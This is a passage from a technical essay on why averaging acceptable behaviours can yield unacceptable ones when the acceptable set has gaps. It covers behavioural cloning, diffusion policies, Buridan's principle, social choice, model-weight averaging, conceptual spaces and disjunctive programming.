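Averaging acceptable behaviours gives an unacceptable one whenever the average falls in a gap in the acceptable set. In the lorry example, the convex hull of the demonstrations only allowed a collision, but a model that learns by copying the demonstrations may average them and target one.

### Steering at the tree

Suppose half of the drivers who meet a tree steer one metre to the left of it, and half steer one metre to the right. An engineer trains a model to copy them, a method called behavioural cloning, and measures its mistakes by squared error. If the tree is at 0 and the model steers to position a, its average error is

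½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

This is smallest when a = 0, so a perfectly trained model steers at the tree. More generally, if the drivers' positions have average m and variance V, the error is (a − m)² + V. Training can't change V, so the error is smallest when a = m.

Bishop (1994) derives this result for neural networks in *Mixture Density Networks* and shows that it holds even with unlimited data. Squared error also can't distinguish these drivers from a group with the same average and variance whose positions form a bell curve centred on the tree. Using absolute error instead doesn't reliably help. With an even split, every position from −1 to 1 has the same average absolute error, so minimising it doesn't rule out hitting the tree. If 60 percent of drivers go left, absolute error is lowest at the position those drivers take, while squared error is lowest 20 centimetres left of the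 tree's centre.

Bishop demonstrates the problem with 1,000 points scattered around a wavy curve. A network predicted x from t very well, because each t had only one x, apart from a little noise. When Bishop used the same points to predict t from x, the network did badly, because some values of x had three possible values of t. Similarly, a robot arm with two joints can often reach a point with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles generally puts the hand somewhere else.

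The banana example from Myers and colleagues has a similar gap between two usable shelves. The top shelf has some space but normally holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of space but normally holds toys. The middle shelf is full, so putting the banana there might knock other fruit down. If half the demonstrators use the top shelf and half use the bottom, a robot that averages their arm movements will reach for the middle shelf.

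Letting the model act at random doesn't help if its actions follow a single bell curve, since the peak may be at the tree. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example of a collision with an obstacle. The problem can also occur when an agent learns from rewards rather than by imitation. In a simulation in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent could earn rewards by reaching any of several goals. When its policy used a single bell curve and it started between opposite goals, the agent hardly moved.

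### Policies that keep both sides

Bishop's solution is a network that predicts several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and probability. For the tree, it could learn one curve centred at −1 and another at +1, each with probability ½. Drawing a position from this mixture picks left or right at random, and the car almost never hits the tree if the curves are narrow. Always choosing the centre of the more probable curve also works. In the wavy-curve problem, that choice gave accurate predictions for every x, but the predictions jumped wherever a different curve became the most probable.

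Diffusion policies do something similar, but the designer doesn't have to choose the number of curves. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with random numbers and turns them into a robot action in many small steps. At each step, a network uses observations of the robot's surroundings to estimate how much of the current action is noise. The program subtracts some of that noise and adds a little fresh randomness. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, such as going left or right. *MARS Policy* (2026) likewise attributes the variety of actions in flow matching, a closely related method, to the random starting point.

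In Push-T, one of their tests, a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target. In some positions, the robot can go around the block on either side. Chi and colleagues report that their policy learned both routes and kept to one in each run. A policy that chose a side afresh at every step might start left and then turn right, just as separate coin tosses can split the couple. To prevent this, their policy plans a whole sequence of actions at once. Across 15 tasks, it improved on earlier methods by 46.9 percent on average.

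Later work shows that diffusion policies can lose one of the routes. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on a version of Push-T in which the robot could turn the block clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so the two directions were exactly balanced. On average, each policy still used its preferred direction in 97.6 percent of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. Different policies preferred different directions, so the task didn't favour either.

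Zhang and colleagues trace this to averaging during training. The standard method adds random noise to each demonstration and trains the network to recover the original. When the noise is large enough, clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations look alike, so the network's best estimate lies between them. As the noise decreases, the network should start to separate the two. A formula calculated directly from the demonstrations separated them and produced both directions about equally often. But at the noise level where separation should begin, the trained networks responded only 5.6 percent as strongly as the formula, so small chance effects in training could push nearly every run in the same direction.

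Their remedy is to pair each demonstration with noise that resembles it, so that different starting noise leads in different directions. In three simulated tasks with two ways of acting, this made the rarer way between 6 and 14.6 times as common. A person with an either-or goal might not need this, because a policy that always goes left around the tree is acceptable unless something blocks the left side.

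### Does keeping both sides explain success?

Many roboticists have credited the success of diffusion and similar policies to their ability to represent several ways of acting. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks by comparing flow-matching policies with policies that had the same network designs but were trained by ordinary regression. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow matching had a clear advantage on only a few, mainly those that required high precision.

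Pan and colleagues then ran three tests of whether the existence of several ways of acting could explain the advantage. In the first, they sampled many actions from flow-matching policies in situations that seemed ambiguous, such as a symmetrical position in Push-T. The actions formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to one side.

In the second test, the robot carried out the average of 64 sampled actions. This should have caused failures if the samples had been split between left and right. But compared with drawing one action at random, averaging lowered the success rate only from 97 to 95 percent on Push-T, from 99 to 97 percent on a kitchen task, and from 80 to 76 percent on a tool-hanging task.

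In the third test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the training data by replacing the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always did the same thing in the same situation. Flow matching's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78 to 58 percent) to 8 (72 to 64 percent). Disagreement between the human demonstrations may account for some of that difference, though the new demonstrations could also have differed in other ways.

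They attribute most of flow matching's advantage to refining each action in several steps and training on noisy inputs. A simple two-step policy with both features, but no randomness when it runs, performed about as well.

The first two tests show that the trained policies had one way of acting, but the demonstrators may have had more. The policies trained by Zhang and colleagues also went one way, even though their demonstrations were perfectly balanced. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues examined the demonstrations themselves. They estimated an average of between 1.0 and 1.25 distinct ways of acting per situation in five standard sets of simulated robot tasks, including Push-T. A few situations may still offer a real choice, but they seem to be rare in these benchmarks.

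But regression failed when they chose tasks with real alternatives. In four simulated navigation tasks, a regression policy averaged the routes and failed every time, as it did when a surgical robot could grasp tissue in either of two ways. Pan and colleagues also found, in a small artificial example, that regression picks an action between the two correct ones when both are correct in the same situation. Regression's good results on standard benchmarks therefore don't show that it can handle either-or goals.

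The tissue task also shows that a policy doesn't need to keep every alternative. One policy learned a single way of grasping and still succeeded 85 percent of the time.

### Why smooth policies cross the gap

Averaging can steer a car into the tree even when no two drivers disagree. Suppose every driver approaching from the far left passes on the left, and every driver approaching from the far right passes on the right. Let s be the car's starting position and f(s) the position it steers to, with the tree at 0, f(−3) = −1 and f(3) = 1. If f is continuous (has no jumps), then by the intermediate value theorem f(s) = 0 for some s between −3 and 3, and a car that starts there hits the tree.

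A steeper policy can hit the tree less often. Suppose the car crashes if it steers anywhere between −½ and ½, and that moving the start by one metre changes the policy's output f by at most L metres. The car must then crash from a range of starting positions at least 1/L metres wide. That range is at least half a metre wide when L is 2, but could be as narrow as a centimetre when L is 100. Pan and colleagues think that policies in high-dimensional robot tasks learn such steep changes. In their kitchen task, a regression policy completed chores in as many different orders as flow-matching policies did, by reacting to small differences in its observations.

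The argument applies only if the acceptable actions are in separate pieces, unlike the sites on the campers' lakeshore.

Choosing a side at random is another way to avoid the problem. The probability of going left can fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as s increases, while every car still passes clearly on one side. But if a program turns random numbers into actions continuously, and some numbers lead left and others right, then some numbers in between lead to the tree.

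Suppose the program draws a number u from a standard bell curve and steers to L·u, but never further than one metre from the tree's centre. The car crashes when it steers between −½ and ½, which happens 38 percent of the time with L = 1, 4 percent with L = 10, and 0.4 percent with L = 100. Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. A program without jumps that often reaches several well-separated actions must either change sharply between them or produce many actions in the gap.

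Their navigation experiments fit the theory. In tasks with two and four routes, the trained programs changed sharply between routes and succeeded in 100 and 99 percent of runs. In two tasks with sixteen routes, the programs changed more gradually, about half of the random inputs between routes gave invalid paths, and only 47 and 41 percent of runs succeeded. Sixteen routes are also harder to learn than two, so the more gradual changes may not explain all the failures. But smoothing a network to stabilise its training may make this problem worse.

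### The ass between two bales

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made a related argument about time in *Buridan's Principle*, written in December 1984. A hungry ass stands between two bales of hay. If it starts close enough to either bale, it goes to that one. If its position an hour later depends continuously on where it started, then from some starting positions it is still between the bales after an hour. The same argument works for any time limit, so from some starting positions the ass starves.

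*Buridan's Principle* generalises this to any choice between separate options that depends on a continuously varying input. No mechanism that obeys the continuity assumption can guarantee a choice within a fixed time. If the driver can brake before the tree, they may be able to take as long as necessary to decide, because waiting is a third acceptable outcome. Otherwise, from some starting positions, the car will reach the tree before the driver has decided.

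A program that steers left if s is negative and right otherwise doesn't fully avoid the problem, even though its output jumps. The computer must first convert a sensor's continuous voltage into a definite number, and a circuit can be slow to settle when the voltage is borderline. Electronic engineers know a version of this as the arbiter problem. They can't rule out a long delay, but they can make it extremely unlikely, so a sharp switch is a good practical solution for most robots.

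Lamport also looked for the effect in psychology and found one study of how long people take to choose between nearly equal alternatives. Its author derived a formula that fitted the data well and gave an infinite time for an exact tie. But the curve the author drew through the data stayed finite, and the paper didn't mention the infinity.

### Combining what several people want

Continuity also limits how a group can combine its members' preferences. In the early 1980s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed three requirements for a rule that combines them. It should be continuous, so a tiny change in one person's view never makes the group's choice jump. It should be anonymous, so it doesn't matter who holds which view. And it should respect unanimity, so if everyone agrees, the group's choice is what they all want. Candeal (1994) recounts in *Topological Aggregation of Preferences*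 that Chichilnisky proved no rule meets all three if people may have any preferences at all.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1983) shows that such a rule is possible exactly when the set of permitted preferences is contractible, which means it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. Every convex set is contractible, and on a convex set the ordinary average meets all three requirements. But a set can be contractible without being convex, as the L-shaped garden is. The campers' lakeshore isn't contractible, because a ring can't shrink to a point without crossing the water or breaking.

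Suppose two campers each name a favourite spot on the shore of a lake and want a rule for agreeing on one spot. They could take the midpoint of the shorter path along the shore between their favourites. This works unless the favourites are on opposite sides of the lake, when a small change to either one can move the chosen spot to the other side.

No other rule can solve the problem. If the first camper's favourite stays fixed while the second's moves once around the lake, the chosen spot moves continuously and ends where it began, so it goes around a whole number of times, n, which may be zero or negative. By anonymity, moving only the first camper's favourite also takes the chosen spot around n times. If both favourites go around together, the chosen spot therefore goes around 2n times. But the campers agree throughout, so unanimity requires it to go around exactly once, which is impossible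 because 2n is even.

*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2001) extends the theorem for sets that are in one piece, so the extension does not cover a choice between two isolated points. For example, two friends who will travel together might each vote for the train or the plane. The rule "take the train unless both want the plane" is anonymous and respects unanimity. It is also continuous, because there are no small changes between two separate points, but it favours the train.

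Suppose the friends also want the rule to treat the train and the plane alike, so that swapping the two names in every vote swaps the result. If one friend votes for the train and the other for the plane, swapping the names only changes who voted for which. Anonymity then requires the result to stay the same, but equal treatment requires it to change. With three friends, a majority vote avoids the tie. With two, they can toss a coin, which gives both options an equal chance. They could also average their votes and buy one ticket of each kind, which would meet every other requirement but be unacceptable to both of them.

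### Averaging the weights of models

Engineers can also average the weights of models, which are the numbers inside them. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses this to balance several objectives without training a new model for each balance. The method starts with one pretrained model and trains a separate copy on each reward. Mixing two copies with weights θ₁ and θ₂ gives a model with weights (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. A developer can try different values of λ after training and keep the one that best suits a user.

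Rame and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to summarise news, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy, and averaged them. They compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, measuring how far each set of results fell short of an ideal, so lower scores are better. The averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained ones 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, whereas the usual method of training on weighted sums needs one for every balance between the rewards.

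Averaging sometimes improved both objectives. Rame and colleagues trained two copies of an image generator to suit different tastes. An average that gave the second copy 10 or 20 percent of the weight scored higher for both tastes than the first copy alone. However, the copies have to start from the same pretrained model. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from scratch, because they may have learned similar things with their neurons in a different order.

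A coin toss between two models would put the average scores on the straight line between the two models' scores. In the experiments on language models, the averaged models scored above that line. They therefore did well, at least in their average scores, but these tasks had no known gap between acceptable answers.

When the acceptable set has a gap, the result of averaging weights depends on what the weights control. Suppose a driving model has one weight, θ, and steers to position θ. Averaging models with θ = −1 and θ = 1 gives a model with θ = 0, which steers between the two positions and hits the tree. Now suppose the model instead chooses left or right at random, going right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ = −5 it goes left 99.3 percent of the time, and with θ = 5 it goes right 99.3 percent of the time. The averaged model, with θ = 0, goes each way half the time and never hits the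 tree.

In the second model every value of θ is acceptable, so the set of good weights is convex even though there is a gap between the acceptable outcomes. The opposite can also happen. At x = 1, the one-neuron network in the first section outputs 0.76 for two opposite settings of its weights, but 0 for the setting halfway between them. If any output of at least ½ is acceptable, the acceptable outputs form a convex set but the good weights don't. So we can't infer whether the acceptable outcomes form a convex set from whether the good weights do.

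Averaging two language models' weights may not give a lottery between their behaviours, even though each model chooses at random between possible next words. Rame and colleagues argue that when the models' weights are close together, averaging the weights is roughly the same as averaging their predictions. But "predictions" could mean the raw scores a model gives to words or the probabilities it computes from those scores, and if the models' answers differ substantially, it matters which we average.

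Suppose two models choose between a brief, a middling and a detailed answer, and treat each answer as a single choice:

| | Brief | Middling | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Second model | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| Average of their probabilities | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Average of their raw scores | 19% | 62% | 19% |

Averaging the models' probabilities gives the same result as tossing a coin to choose which model answers. Averaging their raw scores favours an answer to which neither model gives a very low probability, much as pooling ratings from two camps can favour a compromise. If the raw scores change roughly in proportion to the weights, averaging the weights will also favour such an answer. A middling answer that each model gives only a tenth of the time could then become the most common one.

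Average rewards can't show how often this happens, just as an average of ten pieces of fruit didn't show that the shopper got either none or twenty. Rame and colleagues judged their mixed models by such averages, and the more recent *Evolutionary Soups* also selects its mixtures by their scores on each objective. To find out whether a mixed model gives blends or a lottery, researchers would have to generate many answers to the same prompt and check each one separately.

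## Is a gap only an artefact of how outcomes are described?

Whether an acceptable set has a gap depends partly on how we describe the outcomes. But any method that averages outcomes has to use some description of them, and if the set has a gap under that description, averaging acceptable outcomes can produce an unacceptable one.

The objection that gaps are mere artefacts has three premises:

1. Whether a set is convex depends on the coordinates we use to describe its members.
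2. We are free to change those coordinates or add new ones.
3. For any goal, some choice of coordinates lets a convex rule pick out exactly the acceptable outcomes.

If so, no goal is non-convex in itself, and an either-or goal is just a badly described one.

The couple's trip seems to support this. We can add a third number to each pair of ticket counts, 1 if the couple travels in the same vehicle and 0 if they don't. The outcomes become (2,0,1), (0,2,1) and (1,1,0), and one linear condition, that the third number is at least 1, accepts the first two and rejects the last. The condition also accepts (1,1,1), the point halfway between the two good outcomes, but this does no harm because the couple can't buy one ticket of each kind and still share a vehicle.

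All three premises are true, the third trivially so. We could describe every outcome by a single number, 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The set of acceptable outcomes would then be the single point 1, which is convex. But to write that description, we would already have to know which outcomes are acceptable.

### What new coordinates can and can't do

Changing the units doesn't affect whether a set of outcomes is convex. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof that convex sets stay convex when we shift, rotate or stretch the whole space.

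A curved change of coordinates can make a non-convex set convex. Suppose a photographer needs the brightness of the light multiplied by the exposure time to equal 16. Settings of (2,8) and (8,2) both work, but the point halfway between them, (5,5), gives 25 and spoils the picture. Photographers often count in stops, where each stop is a doubling. In stops, the two good settings are (1,3) and (3,1), and the point halfway between them is (2,2), which means a brightness of 4 and a time of 4, and these multiply to 16. Counting in stops turns the curve of acceptable settings into a straight line, so in this case the objection is right that the gap came from the description.

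It fails for sets in separate pieces. Take the driver who must pass at least half a metre to the left or right of a tree. We can stretch the scale of positions, squash it or reverse it, but the tree stays between the two sides. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, use the general fact behind this, which is that a continuous function always turns a connected set into a connected set. If a continuous re-description joined two pieces into one, and we could undo it continuously, then undoing it would break one piece into two, which is impossible. Every convex set is connected, so no re-description of this kind can make the driver's acceptable set convex. (The same fact lay behind the cars that had to hit the tree from some starting positions.)

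We could remove the gap by describing each position only by its distance from the tree. Positions on the left and right would then share the same numbers, and the acceptable set would be every distance of at least half a metre, which is convex. This works because the description leaves out which side of the tree the position is on. A program that averaged acceptable distances would never aim at the tree, but it would still have to choose a side before it could steer, and the gap still separates the two sides.

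Adding a coordinate is a different kind of redescription. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) studies a kind of network that moves data points along smooth paths that can never cross. One task was to send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. On a line, those paths would have to cross, so the network sent every point to 0, which minimises the squared error. Another task was to separate a disc from a ring around it. Exact separation is impossible without leaving the plane, but the network learned an approximation by squeezing the disc out between the training points. This took more and more computation, and the network did badly on new points.

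With extra dimensions, the network could lift the disc out of the ring. The campers could do much the same by adding height to their map. The lake bed is lower than the shore, so a single limit on height separates the two. The extra dimensions also raised accuracy on a standard set of small colour photographs from 53.7 to 60.6 percent, without adding any weights.

Adding a coordinate leaves the pieces separate. The couple's good outcomes, (2,0,1) and (0,2,1), are still two points, but splitting up no longer lies between them, so a convex rule can include both and exclude splitting up. The booking assistant's memory of the first ticket was one such added feature, and *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) describes adding dimensions as a way to relax the Markov property. This only works if someone thinks of the feature and the method can measure it.

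Sometimes a gap appears only because the description of outcomes omits a feature. This may be true of Egan's surveys, where the dip among voters could disappear if we also counted how well each policy works. But no added feature can make the couple's middle option acceptable, because buying one ticket of each kind would separate them.

### The description that counts

The best answer to the objection is that an engineer's method already has a description of outcomes built in. A model trained on squared error averages steering positions, an aspiration-based agent constrains the expected totals of its metrics, and someone who merges two models averages their weights. A camera program that averaged (2,8) and (8,2) directly would overexpose the picture, while one that averaged them in stops would expose it correctly, although the photographer's goal is the same in both cases.

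So the objection is useful as advice. If a method's coordinates put something unacceptable between two good outcomes, changing the coordinates may be easier than changing the method. But the objection is no reason to worry less about a method that still uses the old coordinates.

Some methods also don't depend on how we arrange the outcomes. If we numbered the couple's options 1 for both by train, 2 for both by plane and 3 for one of each, the acceptable ones would be next to each other. An assistant that scores each option separately and picks the best would behave the same under any numbering, because it never averages the numbers.

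### Are natural concepts convex?

The description people use when they think might have a better claim than the rest. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes that we represent things as points in "conceptual spaces", where similar things are close together. The space for colour, for example, has dimensions of hue, intensity and brightness. He argues that natural properties, such as red, occupy convex regions of these spaces, and that natural concepts, such as apple, combine regions from several spaces, including those for colour, shape and taste.

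Gärdenfors's thesis would be empty if we could pick the space to suit the concept. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word, "grue", for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. On a chart of hue against time, grue covers two separate blocks. But on a hue scale that swaps green and blue on that date, grue fills one block and green fills two. Gärdenfors therefore needs evidence about which space people use, such as their judgments of similarity.

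One reason to expect convex regions is that people may classify things by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. Suppose we call something a dog if it is closer to the dog prototype than to any other. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points closer to the dog prototype than to the fox prototype lie on one side of a straight boundary, and the same is true for every other prototype. The dog region is where all these sides overlap. Each side is convex, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

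Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, replies that prototypes support only a weaker conclusion. If something is a dog, then anything between it and the prototype should be a dog too. That makes the region star-shaped, but two arms of a star can have other animals between them. Straight-line distance is also an assumption. A more general formula is

d(A, B) = (Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

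where the sum runs over the dimensions and p = 2 gives straight-line distance. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which p = 1.7 fitted people's judgments best, and shows that the regions can then be slightly non-convex.

He also suggests that people may give more weight to concepts they know from more examples. In one version, they multiply each distance by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples they have seen. Imagine someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox, so that the multipliers are about 1 and exactly 2. Put the prototype dog at 0 on a line and the fox at 3. An animal at x counts as a fox if

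2·|x − 3| < |x|

which is true only between 2 and 6. Everything below 2 is a dog, and so is everything above 6, with the foxes in the gap. If people learned "acceptable" from hundreds of examples and "unacceptable" from one, the same rule would give the acceptable set a gap, whatever their real wishes were.

As a simpler counterexample, Hernández-Conde argues that swans may be black or white but not grey, so their colours don't even form a connected region. Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, answers that colour isn't part of what makes a bird a swan. We would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way, as European explorers did with the black ones in Australia. He accepts that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions, but says he offers convexity as a prediction to test, and that Hernández-Conde has shown only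 that it could be false. He also knows of no psychological data that support weighting by the number of examples.

His answer about swans is persuasive, and it suggests looking for the concept behind a goal that seems to have a gap. Perhaps the couple's concept of an acceptable trip is really "together", and the number of train tickets matters no more than a swan's colour. But a yellow swan could exist, while the couple can't travel together if they buy only one train ticket. An assistant given only the number of tickets will still find a gap, even if the couple's own concept is simple.

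Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, replace convex regions with star-shaped ones. This matters little for either-or goals, because a star-shaped region is also in one piece. If "acceptable" is a natural concept of either type, gaps appear only when outcomes are described in some other way. Hernández-Conde leaves more room for gaps, because he prefers star-shaped regions but does not require them, and he points out that his swans would be an exception.

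"Acceptable" is probably not a concept of this type. The evidence comes mostly from perception, especially colour, and Hernández-Conde points out that other kinds of concept may work differently. People also group things by purpose. The things to save from a burning house might include a passport, a photograph album and a cat, which have little in common except that someone would want to save them. Tětková and colleagues note that "and" preserves convexity while "or" can destroy it, and people state many of their goals with an "or".

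### Inside a neural network

A reward model can apply a convex rule to its internal features and still accept a non-convex set of answers. Its last layer is typically linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If we accept every answer that scores above some threshold, the accepted features all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and that region is convex whatever the network has learned.

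Take the people who accept replies of about 30 or 75 words but not 48. Let L be the length of a reply, and suppose the network computes two features:

h₁ = max(0, 40 − L) and h₂ = max(0, L − 60)

The reward is h₁ + h₂, and a reply needs at least 5 to pass. A 30-word reply has features (10, 0) and scores 10, a 75-word reply has features (0, 15) and scores 15, and a 48-word reply scores 0. The network accepts replies of at most 35 words or at least 65. The midpoint between the two passing replies in feature space is (5, 7.5), which scores 12.5 and would pass. But no reply has those features, because it would have to be both shorter than 40 words and longer than 60.

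The example needs two features for one input because, with only h₁ or only h₂, the score could never fall and then rise again as replies got longer. More generally, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the inputs in each class form a connected set in networks whose units respond to every increase in their input, if no layer has more units than the network has inputs and the weights aren't degenerate. One extra unit can be enough to allow a class to have separate pieces. For a common type of network built from units like h₁ and h₂, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes each class as a union of flat-sided blocks, which needn't touch.

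A network that can represent a gap may not learn one. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that each of an image classifier's classes formed a connected region. With so many pixels to vary, there may nearly always be a path between two images of the same class that stays within that class.

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity inside networks that classified images, recordings of spoken digits, wrist movements, newsgroup posts and blood cells. For the first measure, they took two inputs that a network put in the same class and marked ten points on the straight line between the inputs' internal features. They fed those points through the rest of the network and counted how many stayed in the class. For the second, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest chain of links between two members of a class, and measured how much of the chain stayed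 in that class.

Both scores were well above what random labels would give, and they generally rose when the researchers trained the whole network on the classes. Classes that were more convex before this training also tended to be easier to learn, with a correlation of 0.22 for the chain measure and 0.24 for the straight-line measure. The link is weak, since even the higher correlation leaves about 94 percent of the variation unexplained. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university report on the study's publication in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025) quotes study leader Lars Kai Hansen as saying that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn".

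Some of that convexity comes from the network's design. In the last layer, the straight-line score is always 100 percent, because the network picks the class with the highest linear score. A network trained to recognise "both by train or both by plane" would also get 100 percent, so a perfect score in that layer can't be used to tell whether a goal has a gap.

The chain score in the last layer was sometimes well below 100 percent. For the wrist movements, Tětková and colleagues suggest that a class may consist of several clusters, with members of other classes between them. Straight lines between the clusters could still stay inside the class, passing through points that match no real recording, just as (5, 7.5) matches no real reply. If so, these networks had convex rules for classes whose examples formed separate clusters.

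Scores from earlier layers are more informative, since nothing forces them to be high. But these scores are for categories such as kinds of blood cell, and a network can sort blood cells as people do without learning anything about what people want. The same caution applies to a follow-up, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which found that convexity in image models correlates with how well the models match human behavioural data.

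Researchers who look for concepts inside networks often assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the space of features. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which extracts chess concepts from a game-playing program, calls this a strong assumption that has a surprising amount of evidence, and acknowledges that it may miss concepts stored in other ways. A search for "acceptable" along one direction could likewise miss an either-or goal. In the example with reply lengths, the search would succeed on h₁ and h₂ together but fail on length alone, because no single cutoff separates 30 and 75 words from 48.

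## How can an either-or goal be specified, and at what cost?

The simplest way to specify an either-or goal is to list its acceptable pieces, plan for each piece separately, and carry out the best plan. This works well when there are few pieces and somebody can write them down. When there are many, engineers can leave the search to a solver or describe the goal in a logical language. When nobody can write the pieces down, a program can try to learn them from examples or ask the user.

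### One piece at a time

Each of the couple's two acceptable outcomes, (2,0) by train and (0,2) by plane, is a single point and therefore a convex set. A booking assistant can find the cheapest pair of train tickets, then the cheapest pair of plane tickets, and buy whichever pair costs less. It never considers (1,1), one ticket of each kind. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't rule out (1,1), since Tchebycheff scoring, for example, can pick a point in the middle of the gap between acceptable outcomes.

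Convex methods become useful again within a single convex piece of the acceptable set. When the target was an average of 0 to 2 train tickets, the agents designed by Dima and colleagues could split the couple by buying only one. If the target is exactly 2 and the assistant can buy at most two tickets, the average is 2 only if every run ends with two. With other targets, such as ten pieces of fruit, the assistant has to restrict actual outcomes rather than the average.

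The couple would also be satisfied with an assistant told only about the train. Their loss would depend on how often the train is full or unusually expensive. Suppose two train seats are available on 90 percent of days and two plane seats on 80 percent, independently. An assistant told only about the train fails on 10 percent of days, while one told about both fails on 2 percent. Or suppose seats are always available, but each kind of ticket independently costs 100 or 200 with equal probability. The average price is 150 with one option and 125 when the assistant can pick the cheaper of two. If the train is reliable and its price is steady, leaving out the plane makes little difference.

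A program can also commit to a piece while it works. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes an image generator that had to draw a window matching either of two reference windows. A blend of the two would match neither. The method guides the generator with the score

h = max(h_A, h_B)

where h_A is at least 0 if the image is close enough to the first window, and h_B is at least 0 if it is close enough to the second. The larger score is at least 0 whenever either one is, so the maximum expresses "or". With different random seeds, the generator settled on different windows, and nobody had to choose one in advance.

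*ActSafeGuard* (2026) keeps a robot arm inside an L-shaped corridor by checking how far the arm can move in its planned direction before it reaches the boundary. This check works for non-convex regions, which some standard methods don't directly extend to. The corridor is connected, but if the region had two separate pieces, the same check should stop the arm at the edge of the gap and leave it in the piece where it started.

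### When the choices multiply

Suppose the assistant books twenty trips for the couple, each by train or by plane. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, acceptable combinations, and each is a separate piece of the acceptable set. If the trips don't affect each other, the assistant can compare train and plane for each trip separately, which takes only twenty comparisons. But a shared budget or a limited number of discount vouchers would link the trips, and checking every combination would mean evaluating over a million plans.

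Disjunctive programming avoids writing out the whole list. As *Pseudo basic steps* (2025) recounts, Balas conceived it in the early 1970s as a way to optimise over a union of flat-sided shapes. Engineers commonly turn such a problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If x is the number of train tickets for one trip and z the number of plane tickets, the couple's goal becomes

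x = 2y, z = 2(1 − y), y = 0 or 1

The variable y acts as a switch between the plane and the train. Twenty trips need only twenty switches.

If y could be any number from 0 to 1, then y = ½ would give (1,1), and the equations would describe the convex hull again. Solvers use this relaxed problem in a method called branch and bound. They first allow fractional switches, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower limit on the true objective value. If a switch comes out fractional, the solver tries 0 and 1 for it separately. Whenever a partial plan's lower limit is above the objective value of a complete plan already found, the solver discards every combination containing that partial plan. With twenty switches, ruling out one setting of the first three eliminates 131,072 combinations.

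How much a solver can discard depends on how the engineer writes the "or". A common method called big-M turns off the requirements of the unused option by adding a large number, M, to them. With M = 10, the couple's requirements could be

- for the train: x ≥ 2 − 10(1 − y) and z ≤ 10(1 − y)
- for the plane: z ≥ 2 − 10y and x ≤ 10y

These work when y is 0 or 1, if the assistant doesn't buy more tickets than it needs. But when y = ½, they allow it to buy no tickets. If every ticket costs 100, this relaxed problem gives a lower limit of 0, which is too low to rule anything out. The earlier equations give a limit of 200, the true cost. They are a hull formulation, which means their relaxed version is exactly the convex hull. *Mixed-Integer Reaggregated Hull Reformulation of Special Structured Generalized Linear Disjunctive Programs* (2026) notes that hull formulations are tighter than big-M and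 may leave fewer cases to check.

The disadvantage is that hull formulations generally need more variables and constraints, as *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Loopless Flux Distributions in Metabolic Networks* (2025) notes. That paper models chemical reactions in a cell. Each reaction runs either forwards, with a change in chemical potential of at most −ε, or backwards, with a change of at least +ε, where ε is a small positive number. Neither option allows a change between −ε and +ε, so the model has a gap for every reaction.

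No known method solves all such problems quickly. If each trip has two possible prices, choosing prices that add up to exactly a given sum is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. But many practical problems have structure that solvers can exploit. *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) cites tests in which a solver handled problems with up to thousands of variables in less than ten minutes each. The paper's own tool, for planning software requirements, handles models with thousands of elements, though only hundreds for some optimisation tasks. It also lets users link two choices. In the paper's meeting-scheduling example, one link makes two steps either both manual or both automatic, just as the couple want both tickets to be of the same kind.

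### Putting "or" in the right place

Temporal logic is a language for describing behaviour over time. In linear temporal logic, as *DeepLTL* (2024) explains, G means "always" and F means "eventually". Suppose twenty friends want to travel together, and an assistant buys their tickets one at a time. Compare two instructions:

- G(train or plane)
- (G train) or (G plane)

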